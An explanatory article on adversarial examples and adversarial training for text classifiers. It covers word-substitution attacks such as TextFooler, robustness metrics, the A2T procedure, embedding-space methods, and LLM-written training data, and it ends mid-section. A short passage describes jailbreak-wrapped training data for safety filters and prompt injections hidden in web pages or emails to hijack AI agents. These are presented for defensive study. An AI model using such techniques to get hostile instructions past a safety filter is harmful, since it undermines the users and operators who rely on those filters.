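# Adversarial training as a defence for text classifiers, and why it is studied apart from attack generation

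## What is an adversarial example in text?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier choose the wrong category, even though the correct one has not changed. In adversarial training, developers generate such inputs, label them correctly and train the classifier on them, usually alongside ordinary text. Adversarial training needs an attack to generate its examples, but some reviews of adversarial text generation treat the defence separately or leave it out.

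### From words to a label

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a classifier first has to turn words into vectors. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes a small film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words. It represented each word as a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, so a review of 71 words became a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. A recurrent network processed the rows in order, carrying information forward from one word to the next, and a further layer averaged the results. A softmax function then converted that average into two probabilities that sum to one, for "positive" and "negative", and the classifier predicted the label with the higher probability. Newer classifiers use different layers in between, but they also start with vectors and end with probabilities.

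Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If that probability was 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; if it was 0.005, the loss is about 5.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can also use a gradient of the loss, but keep the weights fixed and change the input to increase the loss.

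If a classifier *f* gives a text *x* its correct label *y*, an altered text *x*′ is an adversarial example when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* but *y* is still the correct label for *x*′. A computer can check the first condition. The second requires a human reader, but most research uses a proxy instead. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a comparison of defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) use a similarity score between 0 and 1 and require *x* and *x*′ to score at least 0.84. Another neural network turns each whole text into one vector, and the score is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. Researchers disagree about how well such proxies ensure that the original label is still correct.

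*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. After an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with a probability that rounds to 100%, though any reader would still consider the review positive. The attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also fooled much larger language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, when these were used as classifiers.

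### From images to text

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image an ostrich. They also mixed altered inputs into the training of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its error rate on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique on a network of that size.

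Their search was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it with a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss.

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·*m*·*n*. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so thousands of changes that are each too small to see can add up to a different label. A single step also takes little computation, which made adversarial training practical. In the paper's digit experiment,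 this training reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and other colleagues introduced at about the same time, share only the word "adversarial" with this defence. They consist of two networks that train against each other: a generator turns random noise into synthetic data, and a discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or synthetic. The goal is a good generator. Adversarial training needs no second network and produces a more robust classifier. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues already had to address confusion between the two in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they explained that adversarial examples "are not a mechanism for training a generative model".

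The gradient step does not carry over to text, because text is discrete and a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. If an attacker adds the step to a word's embedding, the result will almost always be a point that corresponds to no word. Papernot and colleagues instead searched the dictionary for the word whose offset from the original best matched the signs of the gradient, swapped it in, and repeated this until the prediction changed. On average they changed about 9 words in a 71-word review, and the classifier went from labelling all 2,000 training reviews correctly to labelling all of them incorrectly.

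That result is weaker than it sounds, because the procedure did nothing to preserve the review's meaning. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates gradient-guided substitution with a sentence in which "best movie" becomes "worst movie". A classifier that labels the new sentence negative is correct. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that deleting a "not" also changes a sentence's meaning. This problem hardly arises with images, because small changes to individual pixels don't turn a cat into another animal.

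Readers can also see the changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so invisibility cannot be the standard. It proposes linguistic constraints instead, which may cover meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling and whether a reader would suspect tampering. If the original is "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but looks tampered with. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who uploads a pirated document, for example, does not need to hide the alterations, because the people who download it know about them and do not care.

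Changing a text without changing its meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. A change in meaning can also leave the label the same. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack on a BERT news classifier in which one substitution replaced "Congress" with "Senate". This changes the sentence's factual claim but not its topic, which is all the classifier has to identify.

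Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph. Their attack added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the original text unchanged. When a paragraph about the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and John Elway gained a sentence about a "Jeff Dean" in a "Champ Bowl", the system gave Jeff Dean as the answer to a question about Elway. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers lost only 3.4 points when the researchers added a randomly chosen sentence of this kind, which is good evidence that the correct answers had not changed. Unlike image classifiers, which were too sensitive to changes that do not matter, these systems had a new weakness. They were not sensitive enough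 to differences in meaning, so they could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares its words.

Spammers have been adding innocent words to their messages to get past simple mail filters since at least 2004. Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first adversarial examples for neural networks that process text, but Papernot and colleagues produced some a year earlier. Jia and Liang's paper drew the language-processing community to the subject.

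### How an attack finds its changes

Attackers can alter a text at the level of characters, words or sentences. Character changes include typing errors and look-alike symbols, such as "cl" in place of "d". People read past them easily, but classifiers split text into units from a fixed list before looking up their vectors, so one wrong letter can turn a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. A spelling checker placed in front of the classifier can undo many such edits. Word changes are mostly substitutions, and real synonyms are hard to find. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so the nearest neighbours of "fast" include "slow", as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Many attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. At the sentence level, an attacker can paraphrase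 the whole input or, like Jia and Liang, add to it. Most research on defences, including adversarial training, has dealt with word substitution.

The TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues divides an attack at any level into four parts, all of which are present in the swap of "perfect" for "spotless". The goal defines success, which here means any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The permitted changes are the edits the attacker may try. TextFooler, for example, replaces a word with one of its neighbours in an adjusted embedding space. The constraints rule out some of these edits, and TextFooler keeps a new word only if it is close enough to the old one, has a matching part of speech and leaves the whole sentence similar enough. The search method determines which edits to try and in what order. TextFooler ranks the words by their influence on the prediction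 and replaces them in that order until the label flips. Trying every combination is infeasible, because 50 options for each of the 44 words in an average news item give more than 10⁷⁴ possible texts, whereas a search that visits each word once needs at most 2,200 attempts. Keeping the four parts separate also prevents false comparisons. TextFooler had reported higher success than an older attack that used a genetic algorithm, but when Morris and colleagues reevaluated them under the same constraints, the older search method did better.

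### Threat models and measures

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge makes the largest practical difference. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the output, much as a spammer can send test messages to an account and see which arrive.

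In the threat model used by Li and colleagues, the attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a film review, which is several times longer. The attacker may consider at most 50 substitutes per word, must stay above the similarity threshold, and may query the classifier at most 50 times per word of text. Li and colleagues set the cap on changed words because some published attacks had none and sometimes replaced every word in a sentence.

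Three measures describe the outcome of an attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test inputs correctly before any attack. The attacker then tries to fool it on those 90 and succeeds on 45.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unaltered inputs classified correctly, out of all inputs | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Attack success rate | inputs on which the attack causes an error, out of those first classified correctly | 45 / 90 = 50% |
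| Accuracy under attack | inputs still classified correctly after the attack, out of all inputs | 45 / 100 = 45% |

The attacker skips the other ten inputs because the classifier already gets them wrong. Counting them as successes would raise the attack success rate to 55%, even though the attack did not cause those errors. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that leaving such inputs out of the denominator keeps a model's clean accuracy from distorting the measure of its robustness.

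Any two of the three figures determine the third, since accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Attack success rate can mislead on its own. A second classifier with a clean accuracy of 70% and an attack success rate of 40% would look more robust than the first, but it would classify only 42 out of 100 texts correctly under attack, three fewer than the first, and would be much worse on ordinary text.

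The gap between clean and attacked accuracy can be wide. The TextAttack documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a character-level attack on a film-review classifier. The classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly, and the attack then succeeded on 128 of those 157. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, attack success rate 81.5% and accuracy under attack 14.5%. A stronger model does not close the gap by itself. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1%.

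Both attack measures depend on how extensively the attacker searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a retrieval model, which ranks documents for a search query, before and after adversarial training. At each step, the attack kept several promising altered texts and tried several variants of each. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack success rate far more when the attacker had 8 texts, 8 variants and up to 128 steps than when it had 16 texts, 16 variants and up to 512 steps.

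## How are generated examples fed back into training?

To train on an adversarial example, developers give it the label of the text it came from. They also have to decide how much weight to give these examples relative to ordinary text, and how often to generate new ones as the classifier changes.

### The training objective

The standard formula comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the network weights θ that achieve

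min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) ]

Here *L* is the loss, *y* is the correct label of the input *x*, and *S*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may use. For images, *S*(*x*) can be every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. For text, it is every text that the permitted changes can produce and that meets the constraints. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, a search for the altered version with the highest loss, and the minimum outside represents training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even on that version.

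If the loss is low enough on the worst permitted version, no permitted version can fool the classifier. But an attack may not find the worst version, and a low loss on the texts it did find is weak evidence of a low loss on the ones it missed. For images there is some reassurance, because when Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient attack from 100,000 random points around an image, the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. Text attacks have to search among separate texts, and the shortcuts they use can miss the worst one.

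In the formula, the worst altered version of an input depends on the model's weights. Developers still hold the altered input fixed after running the attack, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on it. Danskin's theorem shows that this also reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neural networks do not fully meet these conditions, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the image experiments.

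Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images alone. With text, developers more often keep the original in training as well. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise the average of

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + α · *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*)

where *x*′ is the altered text that the attack found and α sets its weight. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a film review and 0.3 on the altered version. The losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.3 = 1.204, so the total at α = 1 is 1.309. At α = 0.5 it would be 0.707, and at α = 0 only the ordinary loss would remain.

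The gradient step then changes the weights to reduce this total, and the altered text has most of the influence. The network computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Each example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength equal to one minus that label's current probability. This strength is 0.1 for the original review and 0.7 for the altered one, so at α = 1 the altered text pushes seven times as hard. The step may move the embedding of the substituted word or change how later layers use it. Because the same weights process every other text, a step that corrects one altered review can damage predictions elsewhere. Keeping the clean loss in the total counteracts this.

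BERT condenses each text into a single vector before its last layer assigns a label. Yoo and Qi found that, for each of the six attacks they tried, adversarial training brought the vectors of an original text and its altered version closer together on average.

Older papers sometimes treat adding altered texts to the data and adding a term to the loss as two different defences. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) repeats this distinction and uses "adversarial training" only for the change to the loss. If every training text gets one altered copy, though, training on the enlarged set minimises the same sum as the mixed loss at α = 1. Whether the altered copies stay the same throughout training matters more than this distinction.

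### When to generate the examples

A network updates its weights after each small group of training texts, called a batch. One pass through all the texts is called an epoch. In the simplest schedule, developers train a classifier, attack it once on the training texts, add the resulting adversarial examples to the data and train a new classifier on the combined set. They can also attack the current classifier before each epoch and discard the previous epoch's examples. The schedule that takes the most computation runs the attack for every batch. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested a version in which half of each batch was original text and the other half was text altered to fool the classifier with its current weights.

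Generated examples become less useful as the classifier learns from them. Suppose that after some training on the earlier swap of "perfect" for "spotless", the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the altered text. The push on its score has then fallen from nearly 1 to 0.01, so further training on that example barely changes the weights. The weights have also changed since the example was made, and a different substitute, perhaps "faultless", may now fool the classifier. A set of examples made against the old weights will contain that substitute only by luck.

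Ivgi and Berant compared generating examples once with generating them for every batch, using BERT on long IMDB film reviews. All their methods used the same set of permitted synonym substitutions. They attacked each trained classifier with two search methods, allowing up to 2,000 queries per review, and counted a review as correctly classified only if both attacks failed.

| How the altered texts were made | When | Accuracy under attack | Training time relative to ordinary training |
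|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.2% | 1 |
| Eight random alterations per review, no attack | once | 60.9% | 8 |
| TextFooler | once | 49.0% | 56 |
| TextFooler | every batch | 67.4% | 58 |
| Best-first search | once | 54.3% | 60 |
| Best-first search | every batch | 78.9% | 271 |

The two TextFooler rows are the most informative comparison. They share the same attack and almost the same training time, but generating examples for every batch gave 18 points higher accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy stayed at roughly 93% to 94% throughout, so this gain did not come with a loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

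The schedule matters less when a text has few permitted alterations. Ivgi and Berant also used single sentences from film reviews. These sentences averaged nine words and had about 28 permitted alterations each, and best-first search reached 84.6% on them when run once and 85.3% when run for every batch. The IMDB reviews averaged 242 words and had roughly 10⁶⁴ permitted alterations each, and one attack supplies only one of them.

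Fresh examples don't help if the attack is too predictable. In one of Mądry and colleagues' image experiments, the single-step gradient attack could make large changes to the images and generated new examples throughout training. The network learned to handle the narrow range of images this attack produces but had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

Training on eight of the table's random alterations per review gave more protection than training on one example from the best search, in about a seventh of the training time. Random alterations are adversarial examples only if they happen to fool the classifier, and making them requires no attack. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of running a search-based attack once "seems misguided". Their test favours random sampling in one respect, because the samples came from exactly the set of substitutions that the attacker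 later used. A developer who doesn't know which substitutions to expect would find it harder to get the same protection.

### Why the search is expensive

Training for 271 times as long is out of the question for most developers, and nearly all of the extra time goes into the search. If a text has *N* words and each has *M* possible substitutes, every word has *M* + 1 options, including staying as it is. Leaving out the original text, this gives

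(*M* + 1)^*N* − 1

altered texts. For ten words with four substitutes each, the number is 5¹⁰ − 1 = 9,765,624. A classifier that could check a thousand texts per second would need about 2.7 hours for this one short sentence, and doubling its length would raise the number to about 95 trillion.

Searching even a small part of this space takes many runs of the classifier. A simple greedy attack tries every possible single substitution, keeps the best one and starts again. An average IMDB review in Ivgi and Berant's experiment had 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so each round would take about 350 runs. Their best-first search first hides each word in turn to see which one matters most, then tries synonyms only for that word, which takes about 100 runs.

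Best-first search also keeps a list of the texts it has passed over, so it can return to them. A greedy search commits to whichever substitution lowers the probability of the correct label the most, even though later substitutions may then fail to flip the label. In one of the paper's illustrations, the best first substitution lowers the probability to 0.60, but no later change brings it below 0.5, where the label flips. The second-best substitution lowers it only to 0.65 but leads to texts at 0.45 and 0.40, which best-first search can reach by going back.

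The constraints also take time to check, because many attacks compute a similarity score for each candidate. The neural network that TextFooler uses for this can occupy 9 gigabytes of GPU memory. According to Yoo and Qi, some search methods run the classifier tens of thousands of times for a single example, and adversarial training repeatedly needs thousands of examples.

### A2T, step by step

Yoo and Qi designed an attack that needs less computation, for use in training, and called the whole procedure A2T, for "Attacking to Training". In their experiments with BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, the procedure worked as follows.

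1. Train the classifier on the original data for one epoch. An attack on a classifier that has not yet learned the task would reveal little.
2. Shuffle the training set, so that the attack does not reach the same texts in every epoch, and start an empty collection of adversarial examples.
3. Take the next text and rank its words by their influence on the loss. The importance of word *xᵢ* is *I*(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇*L*‖₁, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With an embedding of three numbers and a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), the importance would be 0.8. If the model splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces.
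4. Start with the most important word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. A2T computes these lists once, in advance.
5. Discard any substitute that is a different part of speech or whose embedding has a similarity below 0.8 to the original word's. Discard it also if the whole altered text scores below 0.9 on similarity to the original, or if more than 10% of the words would have changed.
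6. Run the classifier on the remaining candidates and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. If the predicted label changes, add the text to the collection with its original label. Otherwise, go on to the next word in the ranking. Give up on the text after 200 queries.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with further texts until the collection is 20% of the size of the training set, or until no texts are left.
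8. Train for one epoch on the full original data plus the collection, using the mixed loss with α = 1. Then return to step 2, for three such epochs in all.

The ranking in step 3 saves a lot of computation. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the classifier again to see how much the prediction changes, so a review of 200 words needs 200 runs before the first substitution. A2T ranks all the words using one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. This requires access to the weights, which a developer training the classifier already has.

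Yoo and Qi generated examples before each epoch, rather than for every batch, because they found that the attack and the model being trained would not fit on the same graphics processor at once. The attack needs memory for its own similarity network, and training a model like BERT already takes up much of what is available. The examples therefore become somewhat outdated as the model's weights change during the epoch. With 20,000 reviews in batches of 32, for example, the weights would change more than 600 times before the next attack.

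To measure the savings, Yoo and Qi attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Replacing its deletion ranking with the gradient ranking cut the time to 8,760 seconds. A2T, which also uses a smaller similarity network that needs a tenth of the memory, took 5,988 seconds, about a third of TextFooler's time.

Attacking fewer texts saves even more time. At TextFooler's speed, attacking each of the 20,000 reviews in Yoo and Qi's training set once would take about four days. At A2T's speed, 4,000 attacks would take under seven hours, although some would fail and need replacing. Yoo and Qi varied the share of adversarial examples from zero to 100% of the training set for BERT on IMDB, and the classifier trained with 20% was the hardest to fool. They describe the method as insensitive to the exact share. This comparison covers one model on one dataset, so it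 supports starting with a small share more than it supports 20% specifically. The same procedure also made classifiers harder to fool in most of their other tests, including some with attacks they had not used in training.

A similar share worked best in a study of question answering. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) trained a small language model on different mixtures of ordinary questions and questions whose paragraphs contained a misleading extra sentence, as in Jia and Liang's attack. Mixtures with 10% or 20% adversarial examples improved performance under attack, with an acceptable loss of performance on ordinary questions. At 30% and above, performance collapsed, apparently because the model had learned the peculiarities of the added sentences. To address this, the study added 715 examples of other kinds, such as paraphrases and swapped names, to the original 1,779.

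These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ivgi and Berant, who made half of each batch adversarial without reducing clean accuracy. This may be because their examples changed constantly, so the classifier had less chance to learn patterns specific to a fixed set. Their constraints were also strict, and the tasks differed, so the results don't support a firm conclusion about what share of the training data should be adversarial.

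### The procedure as software

Morris and colleagues had already included adversarial training in TextAttack, their open-source library, in 2020. One command trained a classifier on ordinary data for a few epochs, ran a chosen attack on every training text, and continued training with the altered texts, which it regenerated periodically. Another made altered copies of a dataset once, using the same substitutions and constraints but no search, much like Ivgi and Berant's random alterations.

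In this first version, the altered texts replaced the originals instead of being added to them. Morris and colleagues tried it on a small recurrent network with 3,000 training sentences from film reviews. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Training for 20 epochs against an attack that makes spelling changes raised accuracy under that attack from 23.5% to 35.1% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. Losing the original sentences therefore can't fully explain the larger drop in clean accuracy with TextFooler. TextFooler's looser substitutions may also have given the network misleading examples.

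TextAttack's later training module uses the mixed loss. According to its *Training API Reference*, the user supplies a model, a dataset and an attack, and sets the schedule with a few numbers. The defaults are close to A2T's, except for those that affect how much computation training needs.

| Setting | Default | A2T experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs in total | 3 | 4 |
| Epochs on original data only | 1 | 1 |
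| New adversarial examples | every epoch | every epoch |
| Weight α | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples per epoch | attack the whole training set | 20% of the training set |
| Queries per attack | unlimited | 200 |

With the default settings, a slow attack could make a single epoch take days. The example in the documentation avoids this by generating only 1,000 adversarial examples per epoch. A longer interval between attacks brings the procedure closer to generating examples only once. TextAttack also includes the A2T attack as a ready-made recipe, so users don't have to write the steps above themselves.

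### Language models as generators

The attacks described so far all make small edits and query the classifier after each one. Since 2025, several projects have instead used a large language model to write the training examples. The model can rephrase a whole text at once, without searching through single-word substitutions.

In the simplest arrangement, the language model gets no feedback from the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. A language model wrote the training data, which consisted of harmful and harmless requests and answers covering a list of content categories. The developers then expanded the data by translating and paraphrasing the texts and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used these methods both separately and together. A synonym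 attack could not produce most of the resulting texts.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies the same approach to a classifier that protects AI agents. Attackers hide instructions in web pages or emails that an agent will read, and the classifier is meant to find and remove those sentences. For training, a language model paraphrased the malicious sentences without querying the classifier. The loss gives weight α to the documents with paraphrased instructions and 1 − α to the original ones, so equal weighting means α = 0.5 here but α = 1 in Yoo and Qi's version.

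These paraphrases are much weaker than the attacks the classifier was to face, which repeatedly tested instructions on the protected agent and rewrote them. Training on the paraphrases still reduced the success of those attacks, though it also made the agent somewhat less useful. Liu and colleagues also tried training on small changes to the classifier's input vectors. The paraphrases took more resources to produce than these changes, but generally preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. As with Ivgi and Berant's random alterations, the classifier benefited from varied examples that no search had optimised against it.

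Other projects use a little feedback. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text from only a few labelled examples. At every training step, a language model rewrites a text to make it seem more human. Its prompt includes, as style examples, the most human-looking and the most machine-looking text from a pool of the training data and all earlier rewrites. A second detector, trained to imitate the first, chooses these two examples.

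This method queries the main detector once per rewrite, compared with up to 200 times per text in A2T. However, it also calls a language model at every step, which may well take longer than many runs of a small classifier. The clean loss has a weight of 1, and the loss on the rewrite has a smaller weight, α. Duan and colleagues chose a lower weight because every rewrite counts as machine-written, even if a person wrote the original, so the training data fill up with examples of one class. Without the lower weight, the detector could become biased towards that class or learn the quirks of the rewriting model.

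The language model can also learn to write better attacks. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for Chinese text by improving a generator and a classifier in turn. They first trained the classifier on 405,007 examples. The generator then rewrote each example four times, producing about 1.6 million new texts, and they trained a new classifier on the old and new data. They sorted the rewrites by whether this classifier had got them wrong and by a quality score from 1 to 5 that the generator assigned. They then trained the generator on pairs of rewrites. In the preferred pairs, it learned to favour a good rewrite that had fooled the classifier over a good one that had not.

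Yu and colleagues retrain the classifier from scratch in each round because they found that training the same one repeatedly risks overfitting. This schedule is coarser than A2T's, with only three rounds, but each round adds a lot of new text. To vary the original data, they asked a language model for specific kinds of disguise, including words that sound alike, cultural allusions and irony. Four other language models then voted on whether each text was safe, and a fifth broke ties. Such free rewriting can easily change the correct label, so a check of this kind has to replace the word-by-word constraints of older attacks.

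Some generated examples are meant to change the correct label. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) deals with classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model altered the sentences just enough to change the correct answer. Such examples address the insensitivity to meaning that Jia and Liang found, though they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. For neutral pairs altered to become contradictions, training on these examples reduced the error rate from 28.6% to 15.8%. On a new set of altered sentences, the error rate for the same change fell only from 25.8% to 18.8%, so some of what the classifier had learned was probably specific to the first set.

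## Can a classifier be trained on perturbed embeddings instead of changed words?

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training on text is spent searching for altered texts. Developers can avoid that search by using the gradient to change the word vectors directly. This is called embedding-space training, to distinguish it from input-space training, which uses altered text that a person could read.

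### One gradient step

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced the method for text. They join the vectors of all the words in a training text into one long vector *s* and compute *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *s*. They then add the perturbation

*r* = ε · *g* / ‖*g*‖

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g* and ε sets the size of the change. Suppose a text has one word, its embedding has two numbers, and *g* = (3, 4). The length of *g* is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by it gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). With ε = 0.5, the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4). If the word's vector was (1.0, −0.2), the classifier now trains on (1.3, 0.2) with the original label, as well as on the unperturbed text.

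This method moves numbers in the embeddings further when their gradient is larger, so most of the change that ε allows goes to the words that most affect the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' step for images instead moves every pixel by the same amount. The embedding method should take about twice the computation of ordinary training, because it needs one pass through the network to find *g* and a second to train on the perturbed vectors.

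The network could make the perturbations insignificant by lengthening all its embeddings, since a change of 0.5 matters much less to a vector of length 100 than to one of length 1. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings so that each component has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training text.

Their second method, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the original text, *p*, with those for the perturbed text, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

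KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum over labels of *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

If the classifier gives "positive" and "negative" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the perturbation and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the divergence is about 0.23. If the probabilities stay the same, it is 0. Training reduces the divergence, so the classifier learns to give similar answers for nearby inputs, whether or not those answers are correct. Finding the worst direction takes one more step than before, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original text, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a tiny random vector first and compute the gradient at the resulting point.

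They tested both methods on IMDB film reviews with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The error rate on unaltered reviews was 7.39% with ordinary training, 6.21% with adversarial training and 5.91% with virtual adversarial training, which could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Random noise in place of the gradient step reduced the error less, to 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% with the unlabelled ones added. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss.

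Adversarial and virtual adversarial training also moved the embeddings of some opposites further apart. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It fell to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training.

Virtual adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate. On short sentences from film reviews, with about 9,600 labelled examples and 7.9 million unlabelled texts, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the version with labels lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts dominated the training, which therefore favoured consistent answers over correct ones.

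### Repeated steps and smoother predictions

A single step finds the worst nearby point only if the loss rises in a straight line. Mądry and colleagues' method for images takes several smaller steps, but each step needs another pass through the network. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes better use of these passes. For each batch, the method works as follows.

1. Start with a small random perturbation of the word vectors.
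2. Run the classifier forward and backward once. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient with respect to the network's weights.
3. Add the weight gradient to a running average. Move the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it if its length exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *K* passes, then update the weights once, using the averaged gradient.

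The standard method trains only on the final perturbation and discards the weight gradients from the earlier ones. FreeLB trains on all *K* perturbations, as if the batch were *K* times larger. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with *K* = 3.

Models such as RoBERTa use dropout during training, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. Successive steps would therefore attack slightly different networks, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all *K* steps. On RTE, a small dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and 88.1% with FreeLB and a fixed dropout pattern.

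FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks that includes RTE, from 78.3 to 79.4, and raised the larger RoBERTa's score from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are on ordinary text, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues therefore set security aside and studied why language models seem to behave differently.

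Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, had the same goal. Their method adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss + λ · average over texts of [ max over *x*′ near *x* of KL(*f*(*x*′) ‖ *f*(*x*)) + KL(*f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x*′)) ]

*x* is the text's embeddings, *f*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives for them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty closely resembles virtual adversarial training, except that it measures the divergence in both directions and separately limits the change in each number in the embeddings to at most 0.00001. SMART also has a second penalty, which stops the classifier's predictions from changing too quickly from one update to the next. Jiang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn to see how much it contributed. MNLI in the table is a task similar to RTE, but with 393,000 training examples instead of 2,500.

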